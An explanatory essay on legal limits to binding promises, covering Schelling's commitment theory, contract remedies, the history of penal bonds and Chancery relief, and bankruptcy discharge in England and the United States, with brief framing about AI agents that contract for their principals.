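# Legal limits on binding promises, and whether they survive when AI agents bind themselves in code

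## Why a party wants to be bound, and what a court does when a promise is broken

Contract law is the set of rules courts use to decide which promises to enforce, what those promises mean, and what happens when someone breaks one. In England, the United States and other common-law countries, judges built most of it case by case, and legislatures added statutes and codes. It governs sales, loans, leases, jobs and most other dealings in which one side gives something now for something later. No legal system enforces every bargain in full, although the best-known principle of contract law is that people must keep their bargains. Courts cancel some promises and limit others. When a promise is broken, they usually order the promisor (the party that made it) to pay money to the promisee (the party to whom it was made) rather than do what was promised.

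Legal limits on binding promises assume that a court can intervene between a promise and its effects. Software now carries out some agreements without a court, and AI agents (AI systems that act for a person or firm, called the principal) can negotiate and pay on the principal's behalf. Whether the limits are worth keeping in those settings depends on why a party would want to be bound by a promise.

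### The right to be sued

Company-law textbooks list both the right to sue and the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) argued that the second is valuable because it is the power to make a promise. A firm that nobody can sue will struggle to borrow or to sign a contract, because the other side has no recourse if the firm defaults. A lawsuit is a burden when it comes, but the firm got its loan because the lender knew it could sue.

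A commitment, in Schelling's sense, is a step that prevents a party from acting otherwise later or penalizes it for doing so. Before his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, had largely assumed the problem of commitment away. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) traces much of the later theory to that book. He notes that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who did much to build that theory, credited Schelling with being the first to point out how much the ability or inability to commit matters.

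Suppose a workshop can build a machine for 80 that a buyer values at 150. They agree on a price of 100, which the workshop needs before it starts. The trade would leave the buyer 50 better off and the workshop 20 better off. But once the buyer has paid, the workshop gains 100 if it keeps the money and builds nothing, and only 20 if it builds. The buyer expects this and refuses to pay, so neither gains anything. If the buyer could sue for 150, the value of the missing machine, the workshop would lose 50 by keeping the money and still gain 20 by building. The buyer would then expect it to build, and would pay. The workshop is therefore 20 better off because it can be sued. According to EBSCO's *Contract Theory*, the law-and-economics scholars Cooter and Ulen count turning a game without cooperation into one with cooperation among the purposes of contract law.

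Courts are only one way to make a promise credible. Schelling imagined two parties who each agree to give the Red Cross a million dollars if the other does. Each may be tempted to cheat once the other has paid, but if they split the gifts into many small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment. Reputation works in a similar way between parties who expect to deal again. Strangers who trade only once, for something that can't be divided, have less protection. Even a court can't help against a contractor with no assets to pay damages, and Schelling gives this as an example of a bargain that may never happen.

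The problem is worst for a party that stands above the courts. *The Paradox of Omnipotence* (Law 2005) retells an argument by Douglass North and Barry Weingast about the English and French monarchies. In the seventeenth century both could repudiate their debts, and lenders charged kings more interest than they charged wealthy subjects. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, only Parliament could authorise taxes, and English judges gained secure tenure. The Crown then borrowed far more, at much lower rates. The French monarchy accepted no such restraint and ended in bankruptcy. This comparison covers only two kingdoms, which differed in many other ways, but the result is what we would expect from Schelling's argument.

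### Threats and rash promises

The same power has less attractive uses. In another of Schelling's examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. He makes an irrevocable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $19,000 would now cost him $24,000 in all, so he will not pay it, and a seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet only shifts the gains from the trade toward the buyer. If the seller has meanwhile tied himself to $19,000 by the same method, there is no sale. Schelling noted that the seller can look for the third party and pay a modest sum to have the bet cancelled. He also observed that the tactic depends on whether the law enforces bets. A legal system can therefore prevent it by refusing to enforce them.

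Threats have the same structure. Someone who threatens an act that would hurt both sides has no reason to carry it out once the threat has failed. The threat is therefore not credible (worth carrying out if refused) unless he binds himself beforehand, and Schelling mentions a contract with a third party as one way to do it. Being unable to make a binding promise can also protect someone. Under a secret ballot a voter cannot prove how he voted, which makes it harder for him to sell his vote but also harder for anyone to coerce him. The same inability can be disastrous. Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who would free his captive if the captive could bind himself to silence.

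Promises made freely can also turn out badly. Law distinguishes two failures. Undercommitment is being unable to bind oneself firmly enough to convince others, like the workshop when no one can sue it. Overcommitment is being bound in ways one did not foresee and cannot accept. His example is a country that forbids all divorce and imprisons adulterers. Marriage vows there are highly credible, which should encourage each spouse to invest in the marriage. But they may also deter people from marrying, because a couple whose marriage fails through nobody's fault still can't divorce or start new relationships. Stricter enforcement can therefore lead to fewer commitments, so a legal system has to choose how binding to make promises.

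Two decisions of the US Supreme Court show that choice in practice. In the *Dartmouth College* case of 1819, the Court held New Hampshire to a charter that the British Crown had granted to the college, partly because donors would stop giving if a legislature could later take over what they had founded. The ruling made state charters credible, so states could offer them to investors in turnpikes and canals. When the railways came, the old charters threatened to block them. In 1837 the Court ruled on a complaint from the owners of a very profitable toll bridge over the Charles River, who objected that Massachusetts had chartered a second bridge 260 feet away. Their charter did not mention a monopoly, but they said it implied one. Justice Story, in dissent, warned that no one would risk capital on such terms again. Chief Justice Taney, for the majority, read the charter's silence in the state's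 favour. Law thinks the decision freed the states from the old charters while still letting later investors get a monopoly by having the charter grant one in plain words. The first bridge's owners lost a monopoly that, he concedes, they and probably the legislature had assumed all along.

### What a court can do

Courts can order several remedies for a broken promise, and some bind the promisor much more strongly than others. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American case law reproduced in Open Casebook's *Breach*, lists the main ones. Suppose the buyer has paid the workshop 100 and spent another 10 on a stronger floor, but no machine arrives.

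Courts usually award expectation damages, the money that puts the promisee where performance would have put him. Here that is 150. The Restatement's formula is the value lost, plus any other loss the breach caused, less whatever the promisee saved by not having to perform his own side. The classic teaching case is *Hawkins v. McGee* (1929), in which a New Hampshire surgeon allegedly guaranteed a "hundred per cent perfect hand" before a skin graft that went wrong. The trial judge had told the jury to compensate the patient for his pain and for any worsening of the hand. The state's supreme court ordered a new trial, because the right measure was the difference in value between the perfect hand and the hand he was left with. He had accepted the pain as part of the bargain. The sum is simpler for ordinary goods. A buyer who contracted for wheat at 100 and has to replace it at 120 recovers 20,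 plus incidental costs. Courts don't compensate losses that the promisor could not foresee, or that the promisee cannot prove with reasonable certainty or could have avoided.

Specific performance is a court order to do what was promised. In American sales law it is available for goods that are "unique", which depends on whether the buyer can find a substitute. If no other workshop can make the machine, the buyer has a case for an order. Otherwise he buys it elsewhere and claims the difference in price.

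A court can also enforce an agreed sum. If the machine has arrived and the buyer has not paid, the workshop can sue for the 100 as a debt without proving that it lost anything. This difference between debt and damages mattered in the UK Supreme Court's *King Crude Carriers SA and others v Ridgebury November LLC and others* (2025). The buyers of three ships had promised deposits of 10 per cent, payable into accounts that a third party would hold. The deposits came to about $4.9 million, based on the prices given in a 2025 Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter note under the same case name. The buyers breached the contracts by not supplying the documents needed to open the accounts. The sellers ended the contracts and claimed the deposits as debts. The buyers replied that the sellers could claim only damages and had lost nothing, since on the assumed facts the ships were by then worth more than the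 contract prices. The sellers won before the arbitrators, lost in the Commercial Court and won in the Court of Appeal. The Supreme Court unanimously found for the buyers. It held that the deposits would have become debts only once the accounts were open, and it refused to treat that condition as fulfilled merely because the buyers had wrongfully prevented it.

Fourth, a court can refuse to enforce the promise. For example, if two rival firms agree to keep prices high and one undercuts the other, the firm that kept its promise has no claim where the law does not recognise price-fixing agreements.

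The last is restitution, the return of money or property already handed over. Our buyer would get back his 100 and bear the cost of the floor. Reliance damages fall between restitution and expectation. They put the promisee where he would have been without any contract, which here means an award of 110.

The remedy a court chooses affects how far the workshop will go to keep its promise. If the workshop already has the buyer's 100 and cares only about money, it compares the cost of building with the cost of not building.

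| Court's response to non-delivery | What the workshop owes | It builds if the machine costs no more than |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to enforce | Nothing | 0 |
| Restitution | 100 | 100 |
| Reliance damages | 110 | 110 |
| Expectation damages | 150 | 150 |
| Enforce a sum of 400 fixed in the contract | 400 | 400 |
| Specific performance | The machine | Any amount |

Under expectation damages, the workshop will build the machine unless it would cost more than it is worth to the buyer. The theory of efficient breach starts from this result. The remedies in the last two rows bind the workshop more tightly. Unless the parties strike a new deal, a workshop that faces the fixed sum will spend 300 on a machine worth 150 to the buyer.

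In a 2018 judgment that the law firm Stewarts quotes in *Negotiating damages*, Lord Reed described a primary duty to perform and a secondary duty to pay damages as a substitute, and said that courts enforce one or the other. The essay *Duties and damages* argues that you can't tell much about a duty from the sanction for breaking it, which counts against reading a contract as a choice between performing and paying. On that view, the workshop that pays 150 has still done wrong, because what courts will compel is a separate question from how people should behave.

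### Gaps, default rules and mandatory rules

The workshop's contract will not cover everything that can happen. The price of steel may triple, a flood may close the road, or a new safety rule may ban the design. Each clause takes time to negotiate, most would never be used, and nobody thinks of every event. The parties can also foresee some matters that no court could check. An employer cannot watch for every theft from the stockroom, so, as Schelling noted, the agreement may have to treat a specified loss of inventory as evidence of theft. All contracts are incomplete for these reasons, and a court needs a rule from outside the contract to decide a case the text omits.

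Most such rules are default rules, which apply only if the parties have not agreed otherwise. In *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*, Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott (2016) describe a core of contract law that enforces promises, interprets them and polices how people bargain, and they treat the rest as terms that fill the gaps parties leave. In their view, the rules that survive are the ones that work in almost any trade. To award market damages, for instance, a court need only know the market price and the contract price. Expectation damages are also a default, since the Restatement lets parties fix a sum in advance or exclude some kinds of loss. Taney's reading of the bridge charter worked as a default too, and the *King Crude* judges left room for contracts that say something different.

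A mandatory rule is one the parties cannot contract out of. The rule that a promise extracted by illegitimate pressure does not bind has to be mandatory, because whoever could force the promise could also force a waiver of the rule. Harm to outsiders, as in price-fixing, is another ground for a mandatory rule. The case for one is weaker where neither ground applies. *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law*, an earlier article by the same two scholars, argues that firms contract to maximise their expected joint gain, that the state wants much the same thing, and that it should therefore follow firms' own preferences about contract rules unless outsiders are harmed. Anyone who wants a mandatory rule between two companies has to show either such harm or a reason to doubt that the companies know their own interests. The second is easier to show when the parties are individuals.

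### The day of signing and the day of performance

A promise that looked sound when it was made can look foolish by the time it falls due. When the workshop signed, the expected joint gain from the machine was 70. If the cost of building it has since risen to 170, going ahead would waste 20. Suppose also that the buyer didn't know the workshop, so the workshop had offered to pay 400 for non-delivery to show that it was serious. That offer was a sensible way to win a customer at signing, but after a breach it would let the buyer demand 400 for a loss of 150.

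The outcome of a case often depends on whether the court looks at the day of signing or the day of performance. To decide whether someone held a gun to the promisor's head, it looks at the signing. The Restatement measures the expectation interest by circumstances at the time for performance, whatever the promisee hoped for at the start. A court that grants relief at performance also changes what people can achieve at signing, because the next unknown workshop will persuade nobody with its offer of 400. Law's point about overcommitment suggests an opposite effect, since a workshop that expects relief in a catastrophe may sign a contract it would otherwise refuse. We cannot tell by logic alone which effect is larger, and the answer may well differ between a loan, a job and a ship.

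Courts and legislatures have limited binding promises in eight ways. They give relief from penal bonds and penalty clauses, discharge debts in bankruptcy, refuse to compel work, and prefer awarding damages to ordering performance. They also excuse parties under the doctrines of impossibility and frustration, allow duress as a defence, treat extortion and blackmail as crimes, and leave parties free to renegotiate.

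## Penal bonds and the first relief against them, to 1705

For several centuries English courts enforced some promises at face value through the penal bond, a sealed document in which a person acknowledged a debt much larger than the sum at stake. Lords Neuberger and Sumption wrote in the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015) that the common-law courts enforced these bonds to the letter, while a separate court, the Chancery, restrained creditors from collecting.

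### How the bond worked

Suppose a merchant lends a farmer £100, to be repaid by 1 May. The farmer seals a bond declaring that he owes £200, payable at once. Under a condition written below, the bond is void if he pays £100 by 1 May and otherwise stays in force. If he brings the money on 2 May, he owes £200, even though at interest of ten per cent a year the delay has cost the merchant less than sevenpence.

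Turner's lecture *Common Law Relief from Penalties* (2022) describes a surviving bond of 1676. The upper part, which names the sum, is in Latin, but the condition is in English because the debtor had to understand what he was supposed to do. The bond secured Thomas Fitzjohn's performance of every covenant in a separate deed, rather than a loan, so the same form could secure a lease or a building job. In bonds for money, the penalty was typically double the real debt. The historian A. W. B. Simpson, whose 1966 article shaped most later accounts, called the layout topsy-turvy because the real bargain appears only as a way of escaping a debt. Mortgages were structured the same way. The borrower conveyed his land outright, with a clause returning it to him if he paid on the due date (Rabinowitz, *The Common Law Mortgage and the Conditional Bond*, 1943).

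To collect, the creditor brought an action of debt, in which he did not have to prove any loss. The debtor had to prove that he had met the condition, and he had few other defences. Even payment was no defence if he had left the bond uncancelled. According to Swain (2022), in *Penalty Clauses*, this rule applied in a case of 1486 even where someone had stolen the bond back from the debtor. In the 1590s, a man gave two bonds for one debt without recovering the first, and Justice Walmsley replied that his court had no authority to redress the man's folly.

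Debt cases were routine in these courts. *The Error of Young Cyrus* (2010), an article on insolvency under James I, cites the historian Christopher Brooks's estimate that the two main common-law courts had about 23,000 cases at an advanced stage in 1606, of which about 15,600 concerned debt. Not all of those debts rested on bonds.

### Why creditors wanted it

A creditor with a bond did not have to argue about how much he had lost. *Bracton*, an English treatise of the 1260s, advised adding a penalty where the amount of damages was uncertain. Swain notes that its author borrowed the passage from the Institutes, the Roman emperor Justinian's sixth-century textbook. A jury might put a low figure on the loss from a late delivery or a badly repaired roof, but under a bond the jury did not assess the loss.

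The bond also helped lenders get around the usury rules, which restricted charging for a loan. Debtors argued that a penalty was usury in disguise, but seldom succeeded. The reason, given in a decision of 1313–14, was that a penalty is not as such a payment for the use of money. The debtor pays it for being late and can avoid it by paying on time. A lender could therefore stipulate for a £100 penalty on top of repayment of a £100 loan, far more than he could have charged as interest.

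Borrowers could benefit too. Like the unknown workshop that offers to pay 400 for non-delivery, a farmer with no reputation could use a penal bond to show a stranger that he meant to repay, because lateness would ruin him. But the penalty that made him credible applied equally to a cheat and to a man delayed by a flooded road.

### Relief in Chancery

Some common-law judges disliked the results and gave debtors relief, but their practices never became a rule. In *Umfraville v Lonstede* (1308–09) a man had bound himself to deliver a document by a certain day and offered it at the wrong place. The creditor, who had lost almost nothing, claimed the penalty. Justice Bereford asked him "with what equity (look you!) can you demand this penalty?", and the court refused him judgment. Turner reads this as a judge setting the law aside out of fairness. Swain thinks the case depended more on whether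 the defendant had tried to perform. In the 1590s a law reporter noted that if a debtor came at once, confessed the debt and offered the balance with costs and ten per cent interest, the judges of the Common Pleas would usually "moderate the matter". If he denied the debt or came after the verdict, they enforced the full penalty.

Regular relief came from the Court of Chancery, headed by the Lord Chancellor. The court applied equity, a body of principles that could stop a person from using a legal right unfairly. The Chancellor left the bond valid but ordered the creditor to stop his common-law action, on condition that the debtor paid what he fairly owed.

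At first he did this only in hard cases. Muir (1985), in *Stipulations for the Payment of Agreed Sums*, finds that the old jurisdiction over "fraud, accident, mistake or surprise" covered only two situations. Either the debtor had paid but left the bond with the creditor, who then sued on it, or he had been ready to pay but an unforeseen accident had kept him from doing so on the day. A farmer who missed the day because he sold his wool a week late got no relief.

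Later, the debtor could go to Chancery, pay the principal, interest and costs, and keep the other £100. Historians disagree about when this became routine. Muir puts it in the late sixteenth century, Swain in the seventeenth, and Simpson early in the Restoration, which began in 1660. Some of the disagreement may come from the records, because relying on printed cases can make a Chancery practice look newer than it was. Saunders (2019), in *Corrupt Bargains and Unconscionable Practices*, studied Chancery suits by young heirs who had borrowed against their inheritance. Printed reports of such suits begin only in 1663, but she found unprinted ones going back to 1608.

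Accounts also differ on how far the relief reached beyond money debts. Muir holds that Chancery long refused to help debtors who had broken a promise to do something other than pay money, and he treats a decision of 1783 as a novel extension. Turner says Chancery stayed the action and inquired into the creditor's real loss. The New York Supreme Court's account in *Rogers v Coleman* (1824) is closer to Turner's. On a bond for covenants with a penalty of, say, £50,000, the creditor got judgment for the whole sum over a trifling breach, and the debtor had to go to a court of equity to have the real damage ascertained. The court explained that Parliament passed the statute of 1696 to spare debtors that second proceeding. That purpose makes little sense unless Chancery was already helping them.

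The Court of Exchequer had a common-law side and an equity side. Turner found cases from the 1680s and 1690 in which its judges, sitting in equity, told the parties to litigate the action of debt on the common-law side first and then come back. Some debtors returned after the verdict, and others only after the creditor had begun to seize their property.

### The statutes of 1696 and 1705

Section 8 of the 1696 Act (*An Act for the better preventing frivolous and vexatious Suits*, British History Online) applied to bonds that secured the performance of covenants, in actions begun after 25 March 1697. For example, a tenant has given a £200 bond to keep the covenants in his lease and lets a fence fall down, which costs the landlord £15. The landlord lists the breaches, and a jury assesses the damage from each. The court still enters judgment for £200, but if the tenant pays the £15 and costs,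 the landlord can't enforce the rest. The judgment remains as security. If the tenant later floods the cellar, the landlord can return to the same court, have the new damage assessed and collect that, with the £200 penalty as the limit on what he can recover.

The 1705 Act dealt with bonds for money. Under section 12, in the D.C. Council's *4 Anne ch16*, a debtor who had paid principal and interest before the creditor sued had a complete defence, even if he had paid after the due date. Under section 13, a debtor who had not yet paid could bring the principal, the interest and the creditor's costs into court while the action was pending, and the judges would discharge him from the bond. The farmer who arrived on 2 May now owed £100 and a few pence, and no longer needed Chancery. The Irish Parliament adopted section 13 almost word for word, as the Irish Statute Book's *Administration of Justice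 Act, 1707* shows. These sections did not help debtors who could not pay even the principal, and Parliament dealt with bankrupts in a separate statute of 1705.

Simpson believed that common-law judges had begun to copy Chancery before Parliament acted, and the Supreme Court followed him in 2015. Turner, who went back to the manuscripts, rejects this. Simpson relied partly on *King v Atkyns* (1670), where a lawyer asked the court to halt an action on a bond and find out the real loss. Other reports of the case show that the judges refused, and only advised consent to such an inquiry to "save a chancery suit". Simpson's other evidence was a note by Lord Nottingham, Chancellor in the 1670s, that King's Bench would stop an action if the debtor paid in the true debt with interest and costs. Turner answers that this procedure was not specific to penalties, since it applied to every kind of fixed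 claim, including rent.

His strongest evidence is that creditors kept suing for penalties at common law and winning, and debtors kept paying for a second suit in equity. As late as 1781, a creditor won judgment for a whole penalty before Lord Mansfield, a judge well known for bringing equity into the common law, and the debtor had to seek relief in Chancery. People would hardly have paid for two lawsuits if one had been enough. On this evidence, the common-law courts gave relief because Parliament had told them to.

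### Why minds changed

Muir reports Simpson's explanation that the bond had always in theory been a way to compensate the creditor, and that in the mid-sixteenth century Chancery became willing to look behind its form. This describes the change better than it explains it, because it leaves open why Chancellors acted then and not two centuries earlier. A penalty of double the debt, whatever the loss, is also an odd measure of compensation.

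Muir suggests that moneylenders' abuses played a part, at a time when loans were more often personal than commercial. The obvious example is the heirs Saunders studied, whom Chancery released from ruinous bargains if they repaid what they had received, with reasonable interest. Lawyers have usually explained these cases as protecting the young and weak, or the fortunes of the ruling class, but Saunders concludes that the court cared at least as much about keeping the ordinary credit system working. The suits she studied attacked the terms of the loan itself, so they don't show why Chancery helped debtors who had borrowed on fair terms and paid late.

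General sympathy for debtors does not explain relief against penal bonds well, because that relief survived when another form of help for debtors was abolished. In 1621 James I abolished "bills of conformity", by which insolvent debtors asked courts of equity to make stubborn creditors accept a settlement that others had agreed to. According to *The Error of Young Cyrus*, members of Parliament had attacked the bills as a grievance, the king blamed them for a shortage of money and a slump in trade, and a statute of 1624 closed the remaining loopholes. Relief against penal bonds probably survived because the debtor still paid everything he had borrowed, with interest and costs, and the creditor lost only a windfall.

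The law of mortgages fits this explanation well. In the same period, Chancery was beginning to let a borrower who had missed the repayment date redeem his land by paying late with interest. Muir sees the same principle in Chancery's treatment of mortgages and penal bonds, that the Chancellor would excuse lateness where money could make up for it. In 1720 Lord Macclesfield justified relief against penalties by saying that the court gave the creditor "all that he expected or desired", and he refused relief against forfeitures that money could not make good. I find this explanation of Chancery's practice the most convincing, although it accounts for the form of the relief better than for its date.

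Swain describes a different route to relief in the common-law courts. By the sixteenth century, people enforced informal promises through an action called assumpsit, in which a jury awarded damages. Juries sometimes gave less than the sum the parties had named, and judges let those awards stand. Once the statutes sent bonds to juries as well, a claim on a bond became in substance a claim for loss.

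Creditors kept using the bond after they lost the penalty. Turner owns one from 1777, printed by a stationer seventy years after Parliament had made the extra sum uncollectable on money bonds. Creditors evidently still valued a sealed document that proved the debt. We can't tell from the bond's survival whether lenders turned away riskier borrowers or charged them more.

### Consent given in advance

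A debtor could not sign this protection away in the bond. He had already agreed under seal to owe the full £200, so the relief would have been worthless if his written consent could defeat it. The 1696 Act provided only that a creditor "may" list the debtor's breaches, and some creditors went on suing for the whole penalty. By 1794 the courts had made the procedure compulsory.

Muir describes how creditors could still avoid the 1696 Act by dropping the bond, putting the sum in an ordinary contract "as and for liquidated damages", and suing in assumpsit, where the Act did not apply. Nineteenth-century judges therefore had to decide which agreed sums were really penalties. The law firm CMS summarises the modern test, which came much later, as whether the burden is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest.

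Continental law also began by enforcing agreed penalties in full, and later let judges reduce them. In Roman law a *stipulatio poenae* was a formal promise to pay a penalty if the promisor failed to do something else. Under Justinian's Institutes, the creditor could claim the sum named, whatever his loss. The French Civil Code of 1804 likewise forbade judges to award more or less than the agreed sum. Many modern civil-law systems let a judge reduce the penalty while leaving the clause in force. The German Civil Code, in effect since 1900, allows this at the debtor's request, but the Commercial Code denies it to a merchant who promised the penalty in the course of business. In 1975 France let judges reduce manifestly excessive penalties and made any clause excluding that power void.

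## From 1705: bankruptcy and the discharge of debts

A farmer who had borrowed £100 on a penal bond and owned only £40 could get relief from the penalty, but he would still owe the £100 until he paid it or died. Discharge, which legally cancels a debt without full payment, limits the promise much more severely, because the lender loses money he actually lent.

### Prison for debt

In eighteenth-century England a creditor could imprison anyone who owed him more than £2, before any trial and with no time limit, according to the Cambridge thesis *Imprisonment for Debt and Female Financial Failure in the long Eighteenth Century* (2018). Wakelam (2019), in *Squeezing blood from a stone*, argues that this was an effective way to collect debts, even though prisoners could not easily earn money. He studied the registers of a London debtors' prison, the Wood Street Compter, which list 10,156 debtors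 between 1741 and 1815. Of these, 91 per cent left within a year. Creditors released 84 per cent, which he takes to mean that the prisoner had paid or agreed new terms.

Prisoners sold their goods, borrowed from family and friends, or had their own debtors imprisoned. John Grano, a trumpeter who had worked for Handel, taught music from his cell. Shopkeepers often sold on credit to customers whose means they did not know, and the threat of prison made those customers' promises credible. The registers show that most cases ended in some settlement, but we cannot tell from a release how much the creditor recovered, and some of the money came from relatives who had not promised to pay.

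From 1813 a special court released imprisoned debtors who handed over all their assets (*The fascinating history of debtors' prisons*, Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine). Parliament abolished imprisonment for debt in 1869, although courts could still jail debtors who could pay but refused. Wakelam notes that English prisons held some debtors as late as the 1920s.

### The bargain of 1705

Traders came under a separate procedure. From 1543 a single creditor could complain to the Lord Chancellor, who appointed commissioners to seize and sell the bankrupt's property and divide the proceeds among the creditors in proportion to what each was owed. Later statutes confined this procedure to people who lived by buying and selling, or by handling other people's money, and who owed at least £100. Carlos, Kosack and Castro Penarrieta (2015) point out in *Bankruptcy Discharge and the Emergence of Debtor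 Rights in Eighteenth Century England* that the bankrupt lost everything he had and still owed the balance. So he had good reason to hide whatever he could.

Parliament changed this in March 1706. The Act bears the date 1705 because the English year then began on 25 March, as Legal History Blog's *History of Bankruptcy Discharge* (2009) explains. Two London cloth merchants had recently made off with more than £50,000 in nine months, and the scandal helped the bill pass. In the preamble to *An act to prevent frauds frequently committed by bankrupts*, Parliament blamed most bankruptcies on fraud but also mentioned "unavoidable misfortunes". The writer Daniel Defoe, a merchant who had himself failed, had already contrasted the "Honest Debtor", ruined by losses or sickness, with the "Knavish" one in 1697 (quoted in the *Short History of Bankruptcy Law*).

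The Act freed a bankrupt from all the debts he had owed when he became bankrupt if he surrendered within thirty days, answered questions on oath, and handed over everything except his family's necessary clothing. He could also keep 5 per cent of what his property fetched, up to £200. If his creditors received less than eight shillings in the pound (40 per cent), the commissioners and the creditors' representatives decided what he could keep. A bankrupt who hid property faced death as a felon. The Act gave no benefit to anyone who had lost £5 in a day, or £100 in the previous year, by gambling. At first the commissioners decided who had complied, subject to confirmation by the Lord Chancellor or two judges. A year later Parliament also required the consent of four-fifths of the creditors, by number and by value.

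Carlos and colleagues offer a simple model of why creditors might consent. Suppose a trader owes £100 and could pay, but is considering hiding the money. If the commissioners find it, he pays the £100 plus a penalty. Honesty costs him £100, while hiding costs him, on average, the sum of £100 and the penalty, multiplied by the chance of discovery. With no penalty, he hides the money unless discovery is certain. With a penalty worth £100, he is honest if the chance of discovery is at least one in two, and with a penalty worth £300, if it is at least one in four. Because a cheat forfeits his discharge and his allowance, offering them raises the penalty for cheating. The model also implies that if legislators make the penalty too harsh, some people will not borrow even for worthwhile ventures.

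Creditors did consent to discharges, and Carlos and colleagues estimate from surviving ledgers that about half of all bankrupts between 1730 and 1750 received one. The textile dealer Thomas Griggs paid his creditors seven shillings and sixpence in the pound, returned to business after his bankruptcy, and left £8,000 when he died in 1760. Defoe applied for a discharge in 1706 and never got one. The ledgers are better evidence that creditors accepted the bargain than that they recovered more under it, because clerks recorded the sums paid in only two cases.

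### Discharge without the creditors' consent

The US Bankruptcy Act of 1898 let debtors file for bankruptcy themselves and get a discharge without their creditors' consent. Lenders to wage earners responded by taking future pay as security. In the Northern District of Alabama's *In re Home Discount Co* (1906), the loan carried interest of 120 per cent a year, and the judge described lenders who took assignments of wages from borrowers with little else to pledge.

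The US Supreme Court dealt with this practice in 1934. Hunt had borrowed $300 and assigned part of his future wages to the lender. He filed for bankruptcy in March 1931, and a federal court discharged his debts in October 1932. Eight days later the lender sued Hunt's employer for wages he had earned since becoming bankrupt. The highest court of Illinois had held that such an assignment survived a discharge. Under that rule, any lender could avoid the effect of a discharge by adding a wage assignment to the loan.

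In *Local Loan Co. v. Hunt* (1934), Justice Sutherland of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the lender's claim to wages earned after the discharge, because the discharge had already extinguished the debt they were meant to secure. He added that the power to earn a living is at least as much a personal liberty as a property right, an idea that also underlies the refusal to compel people to work. For a wage earner, he wrote, there was "little difference between not earning at all and earning wholly for a creditor". The Bankruptcy Act existed to give the "honest but unfortunate debtor" a new start, and state law could not take that away.

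Congress replaced the 1898 Act with the Bankruptcy Code of 1978, which is still in force. Under the Code, individuals could choose between Chapter 7, where they give up property and keep their future income, and Chapter 13, where they keep their property and repay part of their debts from income. Filings rose from 0.3 per cent of households a year in the late 1970s to 1.5 per cent in 1999, according to *The Economic Consequences of Bankruptcy Reform* (Gross, Kluender and colleagues, 2020). *Abuse or Protection?* (Michelle White, 2006) reports that credit card lenders spent more than $100 million lobbying for a stricter law.

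Congress tightened the bankruptcy rules in 2005. Filers who earn more than their state's median income now face a means test, which Congress designed to move them from Chapter 7 to Chapter 13. Debtors must wait eight years between Chapter 7 filings, up from six. Extra paperwork and compulsory courses also raised the average cost of a Chapter 7 filing from $868 to $1,309.

Most of continental Europe adopted discharge much later. Germany had no consumer bankruptcy until 1999 and Italy none until 2015. Carlos and colleagues cite a 2012 comparison in *The Economist*, in which an individual waited less than a year for a discharge after liquidation in the United States, just over a year in Britain, six years in Germany and nine in France. The European Union's Directive 2019/1023 requires member states to give insolvent entrepreneurs access to a full discharge within three years, though states may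 refuse it or lengthen the wait for those who acted dishonestly. The Directive only encourages states to treat consumers the same way.

### From petition to discharge

Suppose an American shop assistant owes $30,000 on credit cards and hospital bills and another $10,000 in student loans. She has $2,000 in savings that no exemption protects, and she files under Chapter 7.

She gives the court a petition with lists of her income, property and debts. The filing itself triggers the automatic stay, which halts nearly all collection, including lawsuits, phone calls and garnishment, in which her employer withholds part of her pay for a creditor. Even a lender with a claim on her car must ask the court before seizing it, a step missing from software that sells collateral automatically.

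A trustee then questions her, sells whatever property the law does not exempt, and divides the proceeds. Leaving aside costs, the $2,000 pays five cents on each dollar she owes, so the card companies and the hospital get $1,500 and the student lender $500. Most creditors get less, because most filers own little that is not exempt. *Debt Relief and Debtor Outcomes* (Dobbie and Song, 2014) cites an average repayment of about one per cent in Chapter 7.

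Finally the court orders the discharge, which cancels the remaining $28,500 of card and hospital debt and forbids those creditors to pursue it. She still owes $9,500 in student loans, unless she can prove that repaying them would cause undue hardship. Child support and debts incurred by fraud also survive. If she had a mortgage, the discharge would end her personal duty to pay it, but the bank could still take the house if the payments stopped. The court can refuse a discharge altogether to a debtor who hides assets, much as the commissioners could in 1706. In Dobbie and Song's data on first-time filers from 1992 to 2005, 98.4 per cent of Chapter 7 cases ended in a discharge.

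Chapter 13 suits a debtor who has fallen behind on a mortgage and wants to keep the house. She proposes a plan to pay her arrears and part of her other debts over three to five years, and the discharge comes at the end. Only 48.8 per cent of the Chapter 13 filings in the same data ended in a discharge.

### Why the debtor cannot sign it away

A lender could offer the shop assistant a better rate if she promised never to file for bankruptcy, or promised to give up the discharge if she filed. American courts enforce neither promise. Under the Code she can waive the discharge only in writing, after the case has begun, and with the court's approval. Courts also refuse to enforce indirect waivers such as Hunt's pledge of wages. In his case the Supreme Court relied on *Seaboard Small Loan Corporation v. Ottinger*, which had held that a lender could not use such a pledge to keep a debt out of reach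 of bankruptcy law.

After filing, she may reaffirm a particular debt, promising again to pay it despite the discharge. People usually do this to keep a car. Before 1978 a fresh promise was enough to revive a discharged debt, and creditors pressed for one. Now she must receive written disclosures, sign the agreement before the court grants the discharge, and file it. Her lawyer must certify that she understands it and that it will not cause undue hardship. If she has no lawyer, a judge must approve the agreement unless the debt is a home mortgage. She can cancel it until the discharge or until sixty days after filing it, whichever is later. She may also repay any discharged debt without promising to.

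Thomas Jackson set out the best-known reasons for the ban on advance waivers in *The Fresh-Start Policy in Bankruptcy Law*, a 1985 article in the Harvard Law Review. People borrow on impulse, he argued, because what they buy today is vivid and repayment is far away. They also underestimate the chance that they will fall ill or lose a job. Someone who makes these mistakes about the loan will make them about the waiver too, so leaving the choice to the borrower would not protect her. Her ruin can also harm her children and the taxpayers who support her, although none of them signed the contract. The law professor Douglas Baird likewise connects the modern discharge with the need to protect people from waiving rights they tend to undervalue.

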